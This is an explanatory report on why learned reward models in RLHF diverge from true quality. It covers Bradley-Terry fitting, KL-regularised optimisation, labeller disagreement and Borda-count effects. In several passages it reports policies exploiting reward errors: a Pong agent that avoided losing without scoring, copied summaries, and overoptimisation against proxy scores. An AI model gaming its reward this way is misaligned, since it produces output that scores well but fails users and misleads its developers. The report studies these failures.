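# Why learned reward models fail as proxies: labeller disagreement, presentation cues and reward models that go stale

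## What is a reward model, and what is it meant to measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for the quality of the answer. People, or other AI models acting in their place, compare answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which answer these labellers prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score higher. When the labellers are human, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding what it does, without showing it what to do. The system being trained is called the policy, which here is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt.

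A reward model's score stands in for the quality of an answer, which nobody can compute directly. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold. One answer says in two lines that they won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act only on bacteria. Another runs to four paragraphs with headings, compares three antibiotics, suggests doses, and is wrong from its first line. A doctor can tell at once which is better, but no one knows how to write a program that would judge correctly for every question a user might ask. Earlier researchers tried simple formulas. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts that they trained translation and summarisation systems on measures of word overlap with a reference text, which led to clumsy text that scored well.

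Asking a person to judge every answer is impractical because training produces too many. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had their policy produce two million answers in a training run, for which they collected at most 60,000 human choices. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) estimated that a separate reward model reduces the human effort by a factor of about a thousand. The reward model is trained on a small number of human judgments and then scores many more answers, most of which no person ever sees.

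Some tasks avoid this difficulty because a program can compare the last line of a maths solution with the known result or run code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this stage of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute and leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules and verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, with learned reward models used for open-ended prompts. *RRC* (2026) is a typical example of work with learned reward models. Its experiments fit them to 40,500 labelled comparisons and use them to train a general chat model.

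The division between checkers and learned reward models is not sharp, though. Checkers need a known answer, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that many of them judge only the end of a solution, whereas a learned model can score each step. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several finished answers and to filter training data. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that designers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness. The same paper describes an intermediate method, in which a language model checks an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

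### The pipeline

The standard procedure has four steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets out for summarising Reddit posts.

1. **Sample answers.** The starting point is a language model that has already learned the task from examples. This is the reference policy. For each post the researchers drew summaries from it, from the policy as it stood at the time, and from several other sources, including the post's own author.
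2. **Collect comparisons.** Labellers saw two summaries of a post and chose the better one. Researchers prefer choices to marks out of ten because people make them more consistently; Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers.
3. **Fit the reward model.** The team took a copy of the language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. The published data set holds 64,832 comparisons.
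4. **Optimise the policy.** The policy writes summaries of further posts, the reward model scores each finished summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. No labeller takes part in this step.

Developers can then sample from the improved policy and repeat the process. In step 4, the policy learns about human preferences only through the number from step 3, so it cannot learn anything about them that the number leaves out.

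### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / (exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B)))
                    = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)),    gap = r(x,A) − r(x,B)
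```

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. If the short correct answer about colds scores 1.5 and the long wrong one scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss, which training tries to make small, is

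```
loss = −log P(the answer that the labeller chose)
```

If the labeller picked the short answer, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training pushes the two scores apart. If the labeller picked the long one, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the scores together. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 73 out of a hundred labellers pick the short answer and 27 pick the long one, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap between the scores stays at 1. So the fitted gap reflects how often labellers chose one answer over the other. It doesn't measure whether the 73 were right, or how much harm the wrong answer might do.

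The model also idealises how people choose. With a gap of 5, it predicts that fewer than 1 labeller in 100 picks the worse answer, but people misread and misclick at some steady rate even when the better answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one response in ten is random.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons fix scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If 100 is added to the scores of both answers about colds, the gap is still 1 and the prediction stays the same. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that two reward functions that differ only in this way predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. The arbitrary constant does no harm in training, but it makes raw scores easy to misread. A score of 3 for an answer to a medical question and 2 for a recipe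 does not show that the medical answer is better. Researchers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

The per-prompt constant is a small example of a more general ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which reward functions remain compatible with a given kind of data, even when the data is unlimited. Often many do. The paper treats this ambiguity as harmless if all the compatible functions lead to the same result in use.

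Real data sets are limited, which creates a second, less harmless gap. Suppose that in every medical comparison in the training data, the better answer was also the longer one. A function that scores accuracy and a function that scores length would then rank the answers in each of those pairs the same way. But they rank the answers to the question about colds in opposite orders, and the training data gives no basis for choosing between the two functions. The reward model ends up closer to whichever function its network learns more easily.

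### Training the policy against the score

If step 4 simply maximised the score, the policy could drift into text that no longer resembles language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes the answer than the reference policy does:

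```
KL(policy ‖ reference) = average over the policy's answers of
                         log( policy(y|x) / reference(y|x) )
```

It is zero when the two distributions coincide. The full objective is

```
maximise   average reward  −  β × KL(policy ‖ reference)
```

and its exact solution has a simple form:

```
policy(y|x)  =  reference(y|x) × exp( r(x,y) / β )  /  Z(x)
```

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Z(x) only makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. A larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the short and the long answer about colds 50% each, and the short one scores 1 point higher. With β = 10, the optimal policy gives the short answer 52.5%. With β = 1 it gives 73%, with β = 0.5 it gives 88%, and with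 β = 0.1 practically 100%.

An error in the score affects the policy through the same exponential. If the reward model adds 2 undeserved points for length and headings, the long wrong answer leads by 1, and at β = 0.5 the policy gives that answer a probability of 88%. The KL divergence is about 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) with or without this error, because the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, while the reward determines whether it moves towards the right answer.

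Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. In practice, training may not reach the optimal policy that the formula describes. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the estimated optimum on a task with a known reward, they found a significant gap after two million answers, though longer training largely closed it.

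Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still has an implicit reward, equal to β times the log ratio of the policy to the reference policy, and it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to use a reward model, and it requires no further training of the policy. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger selection. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers state as the exact value. Their counterexample has two equally likely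 answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always picks the better one, and the true divergence is about 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula closely matches the true divergence when there are so many possible answers that the same one rarely comes up twice.

### Proxy, true and gold reward

This report distinguishes three rewards. The *true reward* is the score an answer would get if we could measure the designers' intended objective directly. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses, which here is the reward model's output. Since nobody can measure the true reward, experimenters often substitute a *gold reward*, the score from a stronger reward model or a panel of judges that they treat as correct.

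Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made it standard to use a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured both the proxy and gold scores during optimisation, and the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This design is cheap and exact, but whatever the gold model gets wrong counts as right in the experiment. If it scores long answers too highly, a proxy that does the same will look accurate.

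Between the true reward and the proxy lie three questions, and a bad answer to any of them is enough to separate the two.

Labels depend on who compared the answers. A nurse who compares the two answers about colds picks the short one. A labeller with no medical training and forty more comparisons to do may pick the longer one because its four tidy paragraphs look expert. The reward model learns from both labels, and its score may not match either person's view, let alone the designers'.

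A reward model learns to predict labellers' judgments from the text alone. Even if every labeller chose well, the model may rely on length, headings and a confident tone, because these are easier to detect than a factual error. Such features are called *presentation cues*, and they can raise an answer's score without improving its substance.

A reward model may correctly rank a thousand similar pairs of answers in a test. Training then leads the policy to write things that were not in any of those pairs, such as a brief reply that cites an invented clinical trial. The earlier test doesn't show whether the reward model can judge these new answers correctly. The reward model has become *stale*, even though it hasn't changed.

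### Early signs, 2017 to 2020

All three problems turned up in the papers that established the method. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and had contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons, their robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. In one variant, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The labels in this test came from the game's own score, not from people, so labeller error and disagreement cannot explain the failure. The researchers attributed it to the changing mix of situations the program met as it learned, with a reward predictor that had captured only part of the true reward. They concluded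 that feedback has to continue during training.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to pretrained language models, using a version of GPT-2. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and stopping the labelling early made no difference. For summaries, the policy trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, yet labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of the posts. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, and some labellers may have checked only for accuracy. The researchers concluded that the labellers' idea of quality differed from the one they had meant to teach.

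Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and collected the data in large batches. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. The reward model still favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Under strong optimisation, an earlier reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. Even the researchers who had defined the task agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons.

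## How often do labellers disagree, and why?

Two people who compare the same pair of answers usually pick the same one between 60% and 80% of the time. In one early project, Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of summary comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports 63% agreement between researchers and labellers for HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues released in 2022. Wu also had 50 online participants judge pairs from that set again. They matched the published labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

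Later figures are mixed. In *TaP* (2025), labellers who could choose A, B or a tie gave the same verdict nearly 80% of the time, which the paper contrasts with a range of 60% to 75%. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two data sets that keep every labeller's choice instead of only the majority's. MultiPref has four labels for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. The paper counted a pair as diverging if labellers favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Labellers strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are shares of answer pairs, and four labellers have more chances to split than two, so they don't convert directly into the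 agreement rates above.

Raw agreement can also mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

*PairPref* (2026) contains an extreme case of high agreement with a kappa of 0. One annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of them. Chance agreement is also 99.5%, because someone who accepts everything will agree that often with someone who accepts 199 in 200, whichever item the second person rejects. Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises large differences more than small ones. Both are well below 1, which would mean perfect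 agreement.

People can agree much more closely than this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 answers, and the average correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.967. However, a high correlation over many answers is easier to reach than a high same-choice rate, because agreement on a few very bad and very good answers is enough to produce it, and those extremes are absent when annotators choose between two decent answers.

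### The same labeller, asked twice

Some of the disagreement between labellers reflects their own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

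The conditions should have favoured stable choices, because the questions came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories and the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. But the sample is very small. Treating all 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 77% for the agreement rate, and the interval should be wider because only ten people made the judgments. The gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance. The 24 mismatches were not necessarily reversals, since a participant could also answer "about the same" the second time.

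Other kinds of judgment seem to be more consistent. The 2026 study *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* asked people how similar two answers were, not which was better, and found that judgments were highly stable when the same pair was shown again in reverse order after a long delay.

Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. After a participant had picked an answer, the next page sometimes showed the other one under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One of them, who had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, was shown an answer that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that people remember their choices poorly and will defend the opposite ones, but it doesn't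 measure how often they would choose differently if they saw both answers again. The ordinary procedure also records the label before any such swap could happen.

### What agreement implies for accuracy

Agreement limits how well any reward model can score on a test that uses individual labels. Suppose that each label matches the majority view of a large population of labellers with probability q. Two labels agree if both match the majority or both depart from it:

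```
agreement = q² + (1 − q)²
q         = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2
```

If labellers choose independently and each picks the majority answer with probability q, 68% agreement between two labellers gives q = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reward model that predicted the majority answer perfectly would then score only 80%, because one test label in five goes against the majority.

The calculation assumes that labellers choose between two options with no ties, that they judge independently, and that q is the same for every labeller and every pair. The 63% figure for HH-RLHF doesn't fit the assumption that q is the same for every labeller, because it compares researchers with hired labellers. If the researchers matched the majority 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that the hired labellers matched it only 66% of the time. If q were the same for both groups, each would match the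 majority 75% of the time.

Differences between pairs matter more. Labellers would also agree 68% of the time if they were unanimous on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the other 64%, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The best possible score against single labels would then be 68%, not 80%. These are the extremes, and any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a best possible score between them.

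| Agreement between two labels | Ceiling if every pair has the same q | Ceiling if pairs are either unanimous or evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 63% |
| 68% | 80% | 68% |
| 73% | 84% | 73% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |

The two cases also differ in how much extra labels help. If q = 0.8 for every pair, the majority of three labellers matches the population's majority 90% of the time, so a perfect predictor would score 90% against such labels. If all the disagreement comes from evenly split pairs, three labellers are no better than one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some support to the first case, though it covers coding texts into categories rather than preferences. Language models agreed more with the majority of human coders than with individual coders. The average difference was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance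 agreement.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their own strong preferences only 73.9% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 74% and 85%. The paper's own model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, so it may have had little room to improve. Existing reward models averaged 58.8% in the same test, a shortfall too large for unstable labels to explain.

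The ceiling limits only how accurately a reward model can predict labels. If most labellers prefer the long wrong answer about colds, a reward model that learns to prefer it too will predict labels more accurately but match the true reward less closely.

### Where disagreement comes from

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. For example, an ambiguous text may divide people by age or background when a clear one would not. Five causes of disagreement in preference data are worth separating because they call for different responses.

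Some labels are mistakes. A HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm that finds a generator of the integers modulo n, and one answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A labeller who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss the error. Zhang and colleagues found errors in the answers behind 14% of the diverging pairs they examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Labellers had either overlooked these errors or disagreed about how much they mattered.

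Labellers may disagree because their instructions are vague or change. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, left each labeller to decide whether a copied summary was good. Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" can change which answer wins when the accurate one is short. Labellers' standards can also drift when the instructions stay the same, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this. Users' prompts can be just as unclear. When told to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust database and another printed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, and about a fifth of the diverging pairs involved a prompt like this.

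Labellers may interpret the same instruction differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same person to label the examples again would not reveal the disagreement.

Labellers also disagree because their values and tastes differ. When a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one model refused and another called the question fascinating and answered it. Labellers can understand both replies and still disagree about which is better. Differences in taste divide them more often than refusals do. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Such differences in length played a part in 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

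Finally, a labeller may have no settled preference and answer because the task requires it. In PRISM, a data set with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, one participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three different occasions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not errors. Researchers arrived at the percentages by reading the answers and inferring why labellers disagreed, and the percentages overlap because one pair can have several causes. When three of the researchers classified 50 further pairs from each data set, their agreement on the causes reached kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58. They also had no repeat judgments, so they couldn't tell whether a labeller who picked the short answer about necklaces consistently prefers short answers or would pick the long one another time.

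### Do the labels record preferences at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have worked on how to combine labels without first checking that the labels record preferences. The paper draws on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when a survival rate of 90% is described as a mortality rate of 10%. Labellers have to give an answer even when they have no preference, and the resulting label looks the same as one that records a preference.

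The paper distinguishes four kinds of label. It illustrates them with 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same answer twice, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of label | Example from PRISM | Cases | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | Reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
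| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | Reply that only repeats the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Repair the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference, perhaps not fully formed | Reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

This sorting can't show how common each kind is. The researchers selected cases because their scores conflicted, then categorised them by judgment. They classed all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but content type was one of their criteria. The overall rate of conflicting scores is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 closely matching pairs in PRISM (19.9%) had conflicting scores, though only 65 of the 136 involved an identical prompt and answer. An appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a far larger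 pool of pairs.

Unstable scores also don't necessarily mean that a labeller has no preference. Someone with no fixed idea of what 50 points means for a greeting may score a friendly greeting differently each time, yet always choose it over an insult. Reward models usually learn from choices like this rather than from scores. The paper itself accepts that comparisons between clearly better and worse answers often rest on stable preferences.

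A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. It compared ratings within three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 observations, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2% of people had gaps this large, but the individual shifts cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3, which suggests noise. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% of people had such gaps and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording affected the ratings. Collecting more ratings would not remove a difference like that. However, this evidence comes from one pair and depends on one researcher's judgment that both wordings ask for the same thing.

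The paper's most prominent result concerns the consequences. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. "Inconsistent" has a special meaning here. The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated, for each person and theme,

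```
inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme
                / average variance of equally many of that person's
                  ratings, drawn at random from all themes
```

The inconsistency score measures how widely a person's ratings spread over different prompts on one theme. No one rates the same prompt twice, and a wide spread may be correct. The wording test included two prompts about school records, one about how a school records grades and one about pupils' personal details. The researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful, and on average people did, by 51 to 28. Making that distinction raises a person's inconsistency score. The score also varies much more between themes than between annotators, with variances of 0.036 and 0.008 in the paper's statistical model.

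The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings averaging 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, whereas ordinary noise would not favour either direction. But part of the gap may come from the scale ending at 100, because someone who rates five grave prompts between 95 and 100 has both a high average and almost no spread. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

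The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that drew panels of five from all annotators, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. The majority label differed from that of the all-annotator panels on 17 prompts for the more consistent half and 11 for the less consistent half. The appendix does not explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts or compare the results with halves chosen at random, which would also flip some verdicts. For example, if 45% of people consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five has a majority for "harmful" 41% of the time.

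The tests show that ratings are noisy and sometimes depend on wording, and that filtering by this score would make the labels stricter. They do not show that preferences are missing. By the paper's measure, the average annotator's ratings were more orderly than random grouping would produce. The researchers also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Asking people again is the more direct test, but it takes at least three repeats to distinguish the two explanations of 68% agreement. Applied to one person, the first explanation is that they lean 80 to 20 on every pair. The second is that they have a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Under either explanation, the person would make the same choice twice in a row on 68% of pairs and three times in a row on 52%. The predictions differ from the fourth round on. By the fifth, the person would have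 made the same choice every time on 33% of pairs under the first explanation and 40% under the second.

### Average it out, repair the task or keep it

Good evidence supports treating disagreement as noise when the aim is to estimate what a population prefers on average. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertisements placed in chatbot answers, repeatedly divided its human labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability between halves was 0.975 when the adverts carried a label and 0.966 when they did not, so individual lapses had largely cancelled out. A high value does not mean that individuals agree, though. If 60% of people like an advert's placement and 40% dislike it, two large halves will both show about that split. Averaging also preserves any error that most labellers share, such as the effect of wording in the reactor example.

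If labellers disagree because the question is unclear, it makes more sense to fix the question. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attached a written criterion to every comparison and had three doctoral students judge which answer better met it. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and a further 15% because the labellers still conflicted. Clearer questions therefore left some disagreement even among three people with similar training, and the final data set is consistent partly because the team removed the hard cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that clear annotation protocols improved its reward models across benchmarks, but that some preferences remained ill-defined or not universal.

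Checking whether a task needs repair is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repeats expose careless or unstable answers, but not a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative". To find differences in interpretation like that, researchers have to interview labellers or compare how different groups respond to the same items. Replacing people with language models raises consistency but doesn't show which reading is right. The models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but they may share the same misreading.

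A third view is that some disagreement is legitimate and the data should preserve it. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone from Sabah has good reason to accept the later date, and a procedure that keeps only one answer would discard either 1957 or 1963.

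The researchers collected recurring topics from Malaysian online discussions and had a language model write prompts about them. They gave each of 107 prompts, with three AI-written answers, to three of 20 participants. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason, rather than choosing the best one. On 79% of prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people, though not necessarily the same two. The share fell to 21.5% when all three people had to accept an answer.

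The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, and 18% would have passed the stricter rule. The count alone therefore can't be used to tell whether participants saw merit in several answers or were just easy to please. Their written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, saying that it offered realistic options. The prompts were chosen to divide people and there were few participants. Chua and colleagues present the study as showing that the problem can occur, not as estimating how common it is.

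People can also accept two answers and still prefer one. Two participants who accept both dates for independence do not disagree, but a forced choice could record a disagreement if one happened to pick 1957 and the other 1963. A reward model fitted to those two labels would have no information that both participants found either answer acceptable.

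## What does a reward model learn from conflicting labels?

A Bradley-Terry reward model turns a split of opinion into a small difference between two scores. If 60% of labellers choose answer A over answer B and 40% choose B, the fitted gap is

```
r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405
```

Very different opinions can produce this split. Every labeller may find the two answers about equally good and pick A six times out of ten, or 60% may be certain that A is better and 40% certain that B is, as people might be about the two dates for Malaysia's independence. The labels are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap. Asking more people would only make the figure of 0.405 more precise. But in the first case it hardly matters which answer a user gets, while in the second either answer fails a large group.

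With a weak KL penalty, training the policy magnifies this small gap. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives A 98% and B, which 40% of labellers preferred, only 2%.

### Choices do not record what is at stake

Suppose that getting A instead of B is worth 0.1 to 60% of people and costs the other 40% a full point. On average, people are worse off with A:

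```
0.6 × 0.1  −  0.4 × 1  =  −0.34
```

If everyone chooses in their own interest, A still wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.405 higher. Raising the loss from 1 to 100 would not change any of the labels.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while the students who need the money lose a lot. Family income is a *hidden context*, the paper's term for something that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. The labeller's identity, reading of the instructions and lapses of attention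 are also hidden contexts.

The same paper proves that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer is better on average. The proof uses two answers, A and B, where A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Labels split 50/50 in both populations, so any method must rank the answers the same way in both and will be wrong in at least one.

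In principle, ratings contain the missing information. A model fitted to them by least squares converges on the average value of each answer. But this works only if a 50 from one person means the same as a 50 from another, and some PRISM participants were inconsistent even in their own use of the scale. Averaging also gives more influence to people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

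The ranking learned from comparisons does match the answers' average values if hidden context only adds random noise to each answer's value, independently and with the same distribution for every answer. This reasonably describes careless labelling, but not the Pell Grant example, where one answer's value depends on who receives it.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the fitted ranking also depends on which of them the labellers compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, they beat the others. The conditions are a finite set of answers, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can score each answer independently of the others. They also add a small penalty on large scores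 so that there is always exactly one best fit.

The proof starts from the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at the best fit. Leaving out the penalty, this means that the model predicts the right number of wins for every answer a:

```
sum over other answers c of  1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c))))
      =  sum over other answers c of  P(a preferred to c)
```

Adding ½ to both sides treats each answer as if it were also compared with itself and won half the time. The left side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with more actual wins on the right must have a higher score. The penalty adds another increasing term on the left and doesn't affect the argument.

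For an example, suppose 60% of labellers rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, everyone prefers B to C, and 40% prefer C to A. If they compare only A and B, the reward model scores A 0.405 higher. If they compare all three pairs equally often, B wins the most comparisons and gets the highest score. With C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A, so the model predicts that only 42% of labellers would choose A over B. Including C changes the ranking even though nobody likes C best or has changed their mind about A and B. B gains because it always beats C, while A loses to C 40% of the time.

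The reward model's ranking also depends on how often each pair appears. A regains the lead if labellers compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either of them with C. Developers influence these frequencies, often without intending to, when they decide which models to sample answers from. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of learned voting and decision rules, points out that the policy changes while developers collect the data. The same labellers could therefore produce a reward model that favours B while the policy often writes answers like C, and one that favours A after it stops writing them.

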